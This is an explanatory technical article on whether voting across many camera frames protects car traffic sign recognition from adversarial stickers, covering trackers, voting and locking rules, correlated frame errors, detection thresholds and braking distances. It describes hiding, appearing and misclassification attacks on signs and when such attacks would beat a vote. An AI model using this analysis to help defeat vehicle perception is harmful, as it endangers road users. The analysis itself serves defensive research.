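# Multi-frame agreement as a defense against adversarial traffic signs

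## How does a car turn many views of a sign into one reading?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is a car's camera system for finding road signs and identifying their type. It typically shows the current speed limit on the dashboard or warns a driver who exceeds it. In cars with more automation, its output can also reach the software that brakes for a stop sign. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of TSR for at least thirteen.

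Traffic sign recognition (TSR) relies almost entirely on deep neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples to sort images. A small, carefully computed change to an image can make these networks return a wrong answer, and researchers call such a change adversarial. Signs are an attractive target because anybody can print a sticker or a poster. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that mistakes are also hard to catch, because only the camera can read a sign's face and a laser scanner cannot correct a misreading.

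Much of the research on altered signs scored attacks one image at a time, but a moving car photographs a sign dozens of times before passing it. Multi-frame agreement uses these repeated views as a defense. The system acts on a reading only when enough of the images support it. Evaluating this defense requires both the per-frame success rate, which is the share of single frames (images from the car's camera) in which an attack works, and the per-approach success rate, which is the share of complete drives towards and past the sign in which the system's final output is wrong. The per-approach rate better measures the risk that a car will run a stop sign.

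### From camera image to brake

As a car approaches a stop sign, a neural network called the detector searches each frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. A second network, the classifier, labels the type of sign in each box and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Some systems use one network for both jobs. A tracker then links the boxes in successive frames that belong to the same physical object, forming a track. Finally, a combining rule turns all the labels on one track into a single reading.

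Carmakers do not publish this software, so the clearest details come from research systems. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built one for a $399 computer board and tested it during 55 minutes of driving. Their detector runs on every third frame, and a tracker fills in the sign's position in the frames between. The classifier receives each detected box with a 20% margin around it and chooses among 41 sign types. For each tracked sign, the system stores the last five labels and outputs the most frequent one. It locks a label once that label has appeared often enough with a high enough average confidence. A different label can then replace it only if it collects enough votes and its average confidence exceeds the old label's by a set margin.

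This is a form of the k-of-m rule, which accepts a reading once k of the last m frames support it. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the memory and the lock raised classification accuracy on video from 64.75% to 75.33%. But when they added the same tracking, voting and filtering to a rival recogniser, its precision rose and its accuracy fell from 72.90% to 66.98%, partly because the tracker withheld detections on tracks it had not yet confirmed.

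A driver-assistance system displays the reading, and many cars on sale keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. In an automated car, the reading goes to a planner, which chooses where to stop, and a controller, which works the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, assembled such a chain from existing parts, with a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. A reading that arrives when the car is already too close to stop has almost no effect, so the useful frames of a stop sign end some distance before the car reaches it.

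### How a tracker links the frames

Most trackers descend from SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. SORT processes each new frame in the same sequence of steps.

1. Predict. For every existing track, a Kalman filter estimates where the box should be now. The filter stores the box's position, size and speed, along with how uncertain each of these is, and moves the box forward by one frame.
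2. Match. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the boxes that the detector has just drawn. It scores each pair by overlap, meaning the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, picks the pairing with the best total score, and the tracker rejects pairs that overlap too little.
3. Update. Where a prediction has found its detection, the filter moves its estimate towards the detected box, and it moves further if the prediction was uncertain.
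4. Create and delete. A detection without a partner starts a new track. A track without a partner gets a miss added to its count, and the tracker deletes it when the count reaches a limit.

A car's tracker normally has to confirm a new object before passing it to the rest of the system. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe the usual rule, in which the tracker confirms an object after H consecutive detections and drops it after R consecutive misses. Apollo sets H to 4 and R to 6, the driving software Autoware uses 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, Apollo takes 0.2 seconds to confirm a sign and 0.3 seconds to drop it, while the research tracker takes two seconds to drop it.

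These settings already make the tracker a crude form of multi-frame agreement. With Apollo's numbers, the tracker never creates a track for a phantom sign that appears in only three frames. It keeps a real sign's track through five missed frames in a row and deletes it after six.

### What changes as the car gets closer

SORT assumes that a box moves across the image at a constant speed. That is a fair approximation for a pedestrian seen from a fixed camera, and a poor one for a sign seen from a moving car. The sign stands still, but its image grows and slides outwards faster and faster. Simple geometry gives its size:

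image width = focal length × sign width / distance

The focal length here is a property of the camera, measured in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide appears 30 pixels wide at 50 m and 150 pixels wide at 10 m. The table extends this example to a sign 3 m to the side of the camera's path and a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). At 20 frames a second, the car covers 0.75 m between frames.

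| Distance | Width in the image | Growth by the next frame | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 7.5 pixels | 0.03 pixels | 1° |
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 0.1 pixels | 2° |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 3° |
| 25 m | 60 pixels | 1.9 pixels | 7° |
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 12 pixels | 17° |

The car records 120 frames in the six seconds it takes to go from 100 m to 10 m from the sign. The sign is less than 30 pixels wide in the first 67 frames and more than 60 pixels wide only in the last 20. Wang, Luo and colleagues showed mathematically that, at constant speed, the number of frames that show a sign at a given width is inversely proportional to the square of that width. A vote that counts all frames equally therefore gives most of its weight to small, distant views.

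The number of those views a car can use as votes depends heavily on its detector. The same researchers filmed an ordinary stop sign on sunny days from 45 m down to 4 m. The older detector YOLOv2 found it in every frame within 10 m, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 m, in 31.3% between 15 and 20 m, and in none beyond 20 m. Its successor YOLOv5 found it in 89.4% of frames between 25 and 30 m. Faster R-CNN, a design that trades speed for accuracy, found it in every frame over the whole range.

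Mishra and colleagues also list disturbances from motion blur, the skew from cameras that record an image row by row, vehicles that cover part of the sign, and the glare of oncoming headlights. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats such low-clarity images as one of four main challenges in a test collection of over a million pictures. Mishra and colleagues took three recent models that scored between 90% and 95% at detecting signs in a set of still images, then ran them on the videos from which those stills came. The scores fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on the full videos, which included frames with severe glare or blur that the people who assembled the stills had left out.

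### What tracking gains on ordinary roads

The most direct measurement of a tracker's effect on signs comes from an August 2026 benchmark. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that combines camera and laser data on recordings from Qualcomm's test fleet, using difficult scenes with heavy traffic, covered signs and rapid changes of viewpoint. It reports recall, the share of real signs that the system finds, and precision, the share of the system's detections that are real signs.

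| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, frame by frame | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Detector + OC-SORT (standard tracker) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Detector + BoostTrack++ (standard tracker) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Detector + the researchers' own tracker | 0.74 | 0.71 |

For every 1,000 real signs, the detector alone finds 730 and makes about 376 false reports. BoostTrack++ cuts the false reports to about 268 but misses 40 more real signs. Lazar and colleagues blame its assumption of constant speed, which keeps it from linking distant signs across frames as the perspective shifts. Their own tracker runs two Kalman filters side by side, one that allows for acceleration and one that also allows for changes in acceleration. With both filters, recall is slightly higher than the detector's because the tracker can bridge frames in which blur or a passing vehicle hid the sign.

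The differences are a few hundredths, on private data, and the researchers appear to have tuned their tracker on the same scenes they used for the comparison. The direction is still plausible, because tracking mainly removes false reports that flicker, and a careless tracker also removes real signs. None of the scenes contained an attack. A tracker can filter out blur and glare because they come and go, but a sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach.

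### What an attacker can aim for

Attacks on TSR pursue one of three results.

- A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign. Somebody puts stickers on a stop sign, a human driver still sees a stop sign with stickers on it, and the detector draws no box.
- An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there. Pavlitska and colleagues describe altered logos and advertisements that networks classify as traffic signs, so a shop's advertising board could register as a speed limit.
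- A misclassification attack makes the system read one sign as another. Among the published examples are a 100 km/h sign that a network read as 40 and a stop sign that a network read as a 45 km/h limit.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's full internals and can calculate how each change to the pattern shifts the output. A researcher who downloads a public detector and computes a sticker against it is in this position. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on one model and uses it against another whose internals are unknown, hoping both make the same mistakes. Anyone who wants to fool a car on sale is usually in this second position, since the car's software is closed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an early example, in which altered speed-limit signs misled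 a commercial car on the road even though their makers had no access to the target system.

### Why agreement might help

A printed pattern stays the same while the camera's view of it changes. Between 100 m and 10 m, the sign in the example above grows tenfold in the image and its angle to the camera changes by about 15 degrees. The light on it may change too. A pattern that works at 30 pixels may fail at 150. Multi-frame agreement is meant to make the attacker fool the system from every view that counts toward the reading, which should be harder than fooling it from one.

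Which views matter depends on the attacker's goal and on the rule for combining them. With Apollo's tracker settings, four detections in a row are enough to create a confirmed track. A hiding attack must keep the sign from having a confirmed track when the car needs to begin braking, while an appearing attack needs only four consecutive detections. This rule therefore makes hiding a sign much harder than making a false one appear.

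Attackers also account for the changing view, commonly by computing a pattern against many simulated views at once. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives typical ranges for the simulation: rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, shifts in brightness, and sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original. The largest size is five times the smallest, which matches how much the sign appears to grow between 50 m and 10 m.

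A system can use its many frames to outvote an attack, or it can treat disagreement among them as a warning that something is wrong with the sign. The five-label memory takes the first approach: if three of its labels are "stop" and two are "speed limit", it outputs "stop". *AD$^2$* (2026) takes the second, with a network that examines images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and learns to recognise the inconsistencies that attacks cause. This is difficult because frames also disagree without an attack, such as when a truck passes or a headlight flares. Voting also interferes with detection, because a locked label suppresses every later contradiction that falls short of the margin, and a warning system needs those contradictions as evidence. A car that does both therefore has to check for disagreement before it votes.

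## When does combining frames beat a single frame?

A vote across frames returns the most common reading, so it helps when an attack fails in most frames and hurts when the attack succeeds in most of them. How much it helps or hurts depends on how the system counts frames and how independent the errors are from one frame to the next.

### Rules for combining readings

Suppose a car captures five frames of a stop sign with a sticker on it. Three frames give "stop" with a confidence of 0.62 each, and two give "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.95 each. Majority voting picks "stop", while summing the confidences for each label picks "speed limit".

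- Majority voting picks the label with the most frames, here "stop". A strict majority rule also demands more than half of the frames. Sabouri Dodaran, Taheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot*, use the strict rule on a model car. Their software looks at the last five readings and returns an empty result unless at least three agree.
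- Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidences behind each label. "Stop" collects 1.86 and "speed limit" collects 1.90, so the sticker wins with two frames out of five.
- A k-of-m rule with k = 3 and m = 5 accepts "stop", and with k = 4 it accepts nothing.
- Label locking keeps an accepted reading and sets a higher bar for replacing it. If the three "stop" frames came first, the system may already have locked "stop" before the sticker took effect.

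Weighting frames is justified when they differ in quality. If frames err independently and both labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the best weight for a frame as ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance that the frame is read correctly. A close view that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a distant view that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one close view outweighs five distant ones. If all frames are equally reliable, their weights are equal and a plain majority is the best possible rule, as *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves.

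The trouble is that the car does not know p. It has only the network's confidence, and an attacker computes the sticker precisely to push up the network's output for the wrong label. Counting frames at least limits each frame to one vote, however confident it is. (A system can also vote on the verdicts of an attack detector, the approach of *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023).)

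### A design that votes and then locks

The June 2026 design by Mishra and colleagues keeps five labels in memory for each tracked sign and combines counting, confidence and locking. A label other than "unknown" locks once it fills at least three of the five entries with an average confidence above 0.6. A different label replaces the locked one only if it fills at least three entries with an average confidence more than 0.05 above the locked label's.

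The most frequent label wins by count alone, although Mishra and colleagues call this confidence-weighted voting. Confidence matters only for locking and for replacing a lock.

The system locks "stop" for the stop sign with the sticker after three "stop" readings at 0.62. Two "speed limit" readings at 0.95 don't change the lock. A third fills three of the five entries, and their average of 0.95 is well above the required 0.67, so the lock moves to "speed limit". If the system compares new labels with the average it stored at locking, as the description of the code suggests, "stop" would then need an average confidence above 1.00, which is impossible, so no number of later "stop" frames can correct the mistake.

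On ordinary signs, combining voting with locking raised accuracy by about 10.6 percentage points. Voting alone added only 0.4 points. Locking onto the first confident reading, without voting, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points because the system often committed to a passing mistake. The label changed between consecutive observations 0.69% of the time with both, compared with 2.23% with voting alone. The extra computation took 0.07 milliseconds per sampled frame.

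These figures come from a video of dense night traffic, and Mishra and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same scenario, so the gain on other roads may be smaller. They did not test altered signs, but they did report an ordinary object that had much the same effect as an attack. The classifier labelled a large decorative blue board with writing on it "direction" with a confidence of 0.89. Readings like that are far above the locking threshold, so the system would lock the wrong label and keep it. A system that gives the same wrong label in every frame also has a perfect consistency score, so consistency is a poor guide to correctness here.

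### The arithmetic of independent votes

If each frame is right or wrong independently of the others, the number of correct frames follows the binomial distribution. For m frames that are each right with probability p, the chance that at least k are right is

P = Σ C(m, i) × pⁱ × (1−p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = m

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of m. Take five frames, a majority of three, and a per-frame accuracy of 0.9. The chance of exactly three correct frames is 0.073, of four 0.328, and of five 0.590. They add up to 0.991. A single frame is wrong one time in ten, and the vote is wrong less than one time in a hundred.

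If the sticker reduces the per-frame accuracy to 0.4, the same sum gives 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, so the vote is less accurate than a single frame picked at random.

The table shows the same calculation from the attacker's side.

| Attack succeeds in a single frame | Wins a vote of 5 frames | Wins a vote of 15 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
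| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 99.6% |

Combining frames beats a single frame only if the classifier is right on each frame more often than not. This condition comes from the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, with each frame treated as a voter. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes the optimistic message usually taken from such theorems, that many voters together tend to decide better than one. If a sticker is strong enough to make the classifier wrong on most frames, adding frames makes the wrong answer more likely.

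The 50% dividing line assumes that all the wrong frames get the same wrong label. If three of five frames get three different wrong labels and the other two get "stop", choosing the most common label still returns "stop", while requiring a strict majority returns no label. An attacker therefore has a better chance of beating the vote by aiming for one particular wrong label. Blur and glare are more likely than such an attack to scatter the labels.

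An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares two juries of three whose members are right 70% of the time on average. In the first, each juror is right 70% of the time, and the majority is right 78.4% of the time. In the second, two jurors are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, so the majority is always right.

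For a car, the order of the frames matters as well. An attack that succeeds in 20 of the 100 frames in an approach has a per-frame success rate of 20%, but its effect on a majority vote over the last five frames depends on when it succeeds. If it succeeds in every fifth frame, it never has more than one vote out of five. If it succeeds in the final 20 frames, it holds the majority from frame 83 until the car passes the sign.

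### How many votes are thirty frames worth?

The frames captured as a car approaches a sign are far from independent. Every frame shows the same print, the same network processes it, and the light on the sign hardly changes within a second. At 50 m, the sign in the earlier example grows by half a pixel from one frame to the next, so the network receives nearly the same input each time and will usually give the same answer. Camera noise, vibration and small shifts against the pixel grid can change a borderline classification but rarely change a confident one.

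Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested voting across frames on unaltered signs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used a German collection of image series, each following one sign as the car approaches. They added realistic combinations of simulated rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other disturbances to 392 test series, then took a vote across ten successive frames from each, with the latest reading breaking ties.

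The classifier misread 7.89% of single frames, while the majority vote after ten frames was wrong 3.69% of the time. Part of that improvement comes from the sign appearing larger in later frames, which also lowers the single-frame error. But if the ten frames were independent, with an average error of 7.89%, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The observed rate is more than a hundred times higher.

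Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence between errors to conditions that stay constant or change slowly, which make the classifier repeat its mistakes. Some of this dependence is built into their simulation, because they kept most disturbances fixed for a whole series and let only motion blur and artificial backlight vary. That choice is realistic, though, since dirt or a sticker on a sign stays there for the whole approach.

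The results of Mishra and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their single-frame accuracy was 64.75%. If five readings at that accuracy were independent, the majority would be correct about 76% of the time, but voting without locking reached only 65.17%. The comparison is rough because their accuracy figures count signs the detector missed as errors, and a vote on labels cannot recover those.

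Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem, which they meet when they interview several people from one household. The effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two frames. At ρ = 0 the outcome of one frame carries no information about another, and at ρ = 1 all frames succeed or fail together. Thirty frames with a correlation of 0.5 count as 30/15.5, or about two. Adding more frames barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand frames with a correlation of 0.5 still count as two.

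Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached a majority accuracy of about 94%. The real panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Judging sentences is very different from classifying sign frames, but errors are probably even more correlated across frames, because all the frames of a sign pass through one network, while Kohli's judges were nine different models from seven families.

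Correlated errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence. If five frames are independent and each is right 90% of the time, a unanimous reading is wrong about once in 59,000 cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that voters with similar errors can be unanimously wrong far more often than independent voters would be. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

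The formula is exact for averages. If n equally correlated readings each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n, the same as an average of n_eff independent readings. A vote depends on whether a count crosses a threshold, and the correlation between pairs of frames doesn't determine how likely that is. Two hypothetical stickers show how much the result of a vote can vary when the pairwise correlation is the same.

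Sticker A works in every frame of one approach in four, perhaps when the sun is low, and in a random 20% of frames in the other approaches. Sticker B never works in three approaches out of seven, perhaps when the sign is in shade, and works in a random 70% of frames in the rest.

| | Sticker A | Sticker B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single frame | 40% | 40% |
| Correlation between two frames | 0.5 | 0.5 |
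| Wins a vote of 5 frames | 29% | 48% |
| Wins a vote of very many frames | 25% | 57% |

Stickers A and B have the same 40% per-frame success rate and the same correlation between frames, so they also have the same effective number of votes. Yet with enough frames, sticker B fools the car more than twice as often as sticker A. If the frames were independent, either sticker would fool a five-frame vote 31.7% of the time. The per-frame rate alone therefore can't distinguish the two stickers, and the only reliable way to do so is to drive many whole approaches and count how often the car is fooled.

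The formula also assumes that every pair of frames is equally correlated, but two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are much more alike than two taken 60 m and 20 m from the sign. Five readings spread along the approach should therefore provide more independent information than five consecutive frames, which is a reason to count agreement over separate time windows.

### Where to set the threshold

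A k-of-m rule also determines whether the car accepts a sign as present, which exposes it to both hiding and appearing attacks. Suppose the system divides an approach into five time windows and accepts a sign if it detects the sign in at least k of them. A hiding attack succeeds if the system detects the real sign in fewer than k windows, and an appearing attack succeeds if it detects the false sign in at least k.

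The table gives the success rates for five independent windows and for five linked windows, which share a single outcome in half of all approaches and are independent in the other half.

| Threshold k | Hiding, independent | Appearing, independent | Hiding, linked | Appearing, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 81.3% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
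| 4 | 81.3% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 73.4% | 26.6% |

With k = 1, a hiding attack has to work in all five windows, which happens 1 time in 32. An appearing attack has to work in only one window, so it succeeds 31 times in 32. At k = 5 the two success rates swap. They add up to 100% in every row, apart from rounding, so changing k lowers one attack's success rate by as much as it raises the other's.

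Counting windows cannot separate a real sign under this hiding attack from the phantom, because each shows up in half of the windows on average. More generally, if the hiding attack works in a share h of the windows and the appearing attack in a share a, the real sign shows up in 1 − h of them and the phantom in a. A threshold can tell them apart only if a is smaller than 1 − h, that is, if h + a is less than 100%.

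Requiring a sign to appear in at least k of five windows helps against weaker attacks. If hiding a real sign and creating a phantom one each work in 20% of independent windows, k = 3 limits both attacks to a 5.8% success rate, and a majority vote over fifteen windows limits them to 0.4%. If each works in 80% of windows, the phantom appears more often than the real sign, and both attacks succeed 94.2% of the time at k = 3. Lowering k to 1 still leaves a 32.8% chance of hiding the sign and lets the phantom through almost every time.

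Linked windows weaken the protection at both ends of the range of k. With k = 1, hiding succeeds in 26.6% of approaches instead of 3.1%, because the attacker no longer needs five independent successes. If all five windows always shared one outcome, every entry in the table would be 50% regardless of k.

Ordinary signs limit the choice of k as well. If a window reports an unaltered sign 90% of the time, a rule with k = 5 accepts only 59% of real signs, while k = 3 accepts 99.1%. Requiring near-unanimity from a larger number of voters also rejects too many real signs. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two voters dissent in about 61%. If each window has a 2% chance of a false report, k = 1 produces a phantom sign at 9.6% of the places where the rule runs, compared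 with 0.008% for k = 3. Without an attacker, a threshold near the middle is therefore sensible.

The rule also runs more than once in an approach. Suppose an appearing attack works in 20% of frames, and the rule accepts a sign detected in at least three of five frames. If the frames are independent, the attack has a 5.8% chance of succeeding in a given group of five. Over ten separate groups, it has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, and overlapping groups give it further chances. If the car then remembers the sign until it has passed it, one successful group is enough, so the whole approach works like a rule with k = 1, whatever number the designer chose for a single group. Wang, Xie and colleagues base their success measures for commercial cars on this memory.

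A designer can still choose which mistake to prefer for each type of sign. A low threshold for stop signs and a high one for any sign that raises the speed limit would make the car err towards stopping and driving slowly. However, the car may then brake in moving traffic for a printed picture of a stop sign.

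## How much time and road does waiting for agreement use up?

A car keeps moving while its software waits for frames to agree. The road it covers in that time is the consensus distance:

consensus distance = speed × number of frames / frame rate

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and 20 frames a second, ten frames take 0.5 seconds, during which the car travels 6.7 m. A car 100 m from a stop sign can easily spare that distance, but a car 20 m away may need it for braking.

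### The braking budget

A car that brakes from speed v with a steady deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2a. To stop at the sign, the car has to finish detecting, waiting and computing before it comes that close:

detection distance − consensus distance − speed × processing delay ≥ v²/2a

The detection distance is how far away the sign is when the detector starts to find it reliably. The processing delay is the time from taking a picture to having a label for it.

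Wang, Luo and colleagues use 3.4 m/s² as a safe deceleration and 6.0 m/s² as the maximum. At 30 mph, a car needs 26 m to stop at the safe deceleration and 15 m at the maximum. If reliable detection starts 20 to 25 m from the sign, braking at the maximum leaves 5 to 10 m for waiting, or about 7 to 15 frames. Braking at the safe deceleration leaves no room to wait, because the car should have started to brake before the detector found the sign. A processing delay of 0.1 seconds uses another 1.3 m, or two frames.

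The number of frames available for agreement depends heavily on the detector. In the stop-sign recordings by Wang, Luo and colleagues, YOLOv3 found the unaltered sign in every frame up to 20 m away, and YOLOv5 found it in 98.7% of frames between 20 and 25 m. With hard braking from 30 mph and a delay of 0.1 seconds, YOLOv3 has 5 frames before the car must brake and YOLOv5 has 12. Faster R-CNN (range 45 m) has 42, and YOLOv2 (range 10 m) has none. The recordings came from a phone, so a car's own camera would give different distances.

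### Faster roads and sharper cameras

The next table shows how much road a car uses at three speeds, with ten frames at 20 frames a second and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The last column gives the total, first for hard braking and then for gentle braking.

| Speed | Ten frames | Processing | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) | Detection distance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, 30 mph (48 km/h) | 6.7 m | 1.3 m | 15 m | 26 m | 23 m / 34 m |
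| Rural, 55 mph (89 km/h) | 12.3 m | 2.5 m | 50 m | 89 m | 65 m / 104 m |
| Motorway, 70 mph (113 km/h) | 15.6 m | 3.1 m | 82 m | 144 m | 100 m / 163 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while consensus distance grows only in proportion to speed. With hard braking, waiting for ten frames takes up 29% of the required distance at 30 mph and 16% at 70 mph. The main difficulty on a fast road is seeing the sign early enough. With the camera from the earlier example, the sign is 65 pixels wide at 23 m and 15 pixels at 100 m.

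Doubling the focal length in pixels doubles the distance at which the sign is large enough for a detector. A manufacturer can do that with a longer lens, or with a sensor that has twice as many pixels across the same view. The number of frames left for waiting more than doubles, because the braking distance stays the same. This table gives the new numbers, again with hard braking first and gentle braking second.

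| Reliable detection from | 30 mph | 55 mph | 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 50 m | 50 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100 m | 124 / 107 | 38 / 7 | 9 / 0 |
| 150 m | 199 / 182 | 79 / 47 | 41 / 1 |

A higher frame rate would also give more frames over the same stretch of road, but those frames would be more alike than the extra views gained by detecting the sign from farther away.

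### Measured delays

Twenty frames a second is optimistic for cheap hardware. The recogniser that Mishra and colleagues built processed 31.63 frames a second on recorded video but only 16.18 in a moving car. In the car, detection and tracking took 66 milliseconds instead of 37, and classification took 35 milliseconds per sign instead of 22. They suspect that camera capture, logging and changes in the processor's clock speed caused the slowdown, but they did not measure these separately.

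The two steps together take about 0.1 seconds for one sign, which is the delay in the tables above. Each further sign in the frame adds another classification. The busiest frames in the test videos held eleven signs and would take about 0.45 seconds at the processing speeds measured in the car, or 6 m of travel at 30 mph.

The system also detects signs only on every third frame, so it collected about five readings a second in the car. At the trial's top speed of 71 km/h, the car moved about 4 m between readings, so the three matching readings needed to lock a label span at least 8 m. At 30 mph, ten readings at this rate would take 25 m, the whole detection distance in the example. Mishra and colleagues calculate that a sign visible for two to three seconds still leaves time to lock a label. In a small number of high-speed frames, the sign left the view too soon, a risk they associate with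 exit ramps and junction signs.

Running the detector on every frame cut the processing speed on recorded video to 13.25 frames a second, below the 15 that the researchers treat as the minimum for live use. Letting the software skip more frames when it was busy raised the frame rate by 11 to 13% but lowered recall by 19 to 26 percentage points, because the software is busiest where there are many signs.

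Other recognisers run at very different speeds on the same board. A two-stage system that Anoop and colleagues published in 2025 ran at 7.72 frames a second, so ten frames would take 17 m at 30 mph. The recogniser YOLO-TS reached 38.90 frames a second. The board can do up to 67 trillion operations a second, while the researchers cite 5 trillion for a chip typical of the front cameras in production cars. Carmakers probably use better-optimised software, so these speeds don't apply directly to cars on sale.

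### Stop signs and speed limits

The full budget applies to a stop sign because the car has to act before reaching it. A speed limit generally applies from the sign onward, so a system that only displays the limit can decide as the car passes. At 30 mph, with detection from 25 m and the sign in view until 4 m, that system can use 31 frames, compared with 12 for a stop sign.

If the car only has to slow to a lower speed by the time it passes the sign, it needs less braking distance than for a full stop, which leaves more road for reaching agreement. Slowing from speed v to speed u takes a distance of (v² − u²)/2a, where a is the deceleration. With gentle braking, going from 70 to 50 mph takes about 71 m, half the distance of a full stop from 70 mph.

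The harm from a late decision also depends on the sign. A car that recognises a lower limit ten frames late at 70 mph drives too fast for another 16 m, and one that recognises a stop sign ten frames late may end up in the junction. When a sign raises the limit, a late reading only delays the car slightly, so the system can collect many frames before it lets the car speed up.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

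Waiting for a fixed number of frames uses more road than necessary when the sign is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a similar problem during the Second World War, according to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs with a test that required a fixed number of firings, such as 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the better design after a few hundred. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked on the problem as government analysts, then passed it on to Wald.

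Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running comparison of two explanations, which for a car could be "this is a stop sign" and "this is a speed limit sign".

1. Before any frame arrives, the ratio is 1.
2. After each frame, multiply the ratio by the probability of that reading if the sign is a stop sign, divided by its probability if the sign is a speed limit.
3. If the ratio reaches A = (1−β)/α, accept "stop". If it falls to B = β/(1−α), accept "speed limit". Otherwise, take another frame.

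Here α is the tolerated chance of accepting "stop" for a speed limit, and β is the tolerated chance of the opposite mistake.

Suppose each frame is right 90% of the time, and the designer tolerates an error rate of 0.1% in either direction. A "stop" reading multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a "speed limit" reading divides it by 9. The upper threshold A is 999. A lead of three votes gives a ratio of 729, and a lead of four gives 6,561, so the test accepts a label once it is four votes ahead.

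If the frames are independent, the first four agree on the right label 66% of the time, and at 30 mph the car travels 2.7 m during those four frames. Agreement takes five frames on average, or 3.4 m. A majority vote of fixed length needs nine frames, or 6.0 m, to get its error rate below 0.1%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Wald's test, because a majority vote can also stop early. A five-of-nine vote that ends once five frames agree takes 5.6 frames on average, so most of the saving comes from stopping early. Wald's test is still more accurate here, with an error rate of 0.015% compared with 0.089% for the vote.

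Accepting weaker evidence makes the test much faster but much less accurate. QuantEcon simulated two explanations that were hard to tell apart, with target error rates of 5% and 10%. The test took 11.1 observations on average, and the actual error rates were 3.3% and 7.0%. With much looser thresholds, it took 2.2 observations, and the error rates rose to 14.6% and 41.0%.

A car has to choose among dozens of signs. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) gives the version of the test for more than two classes, which accepts a class only when the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for every other class by a set threshold.

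### What correlated frames do to the test

Multiplying by 9 for each frame is correct only if each frame adds independent evidence. Suppose instead that all frames share one outcome in half of the approaches, like the time windows in the earlier table, and that each frame is still right 90% of the time. In one in ten of these linked approaches, every frame is wrong, and the test accepts the wrong label after four frames. The overall error rate is then 5%, fifty times the target. Requiring a lead of ten or twenty votes would not lower it, because the linked frames would still all agree on the wrong label.

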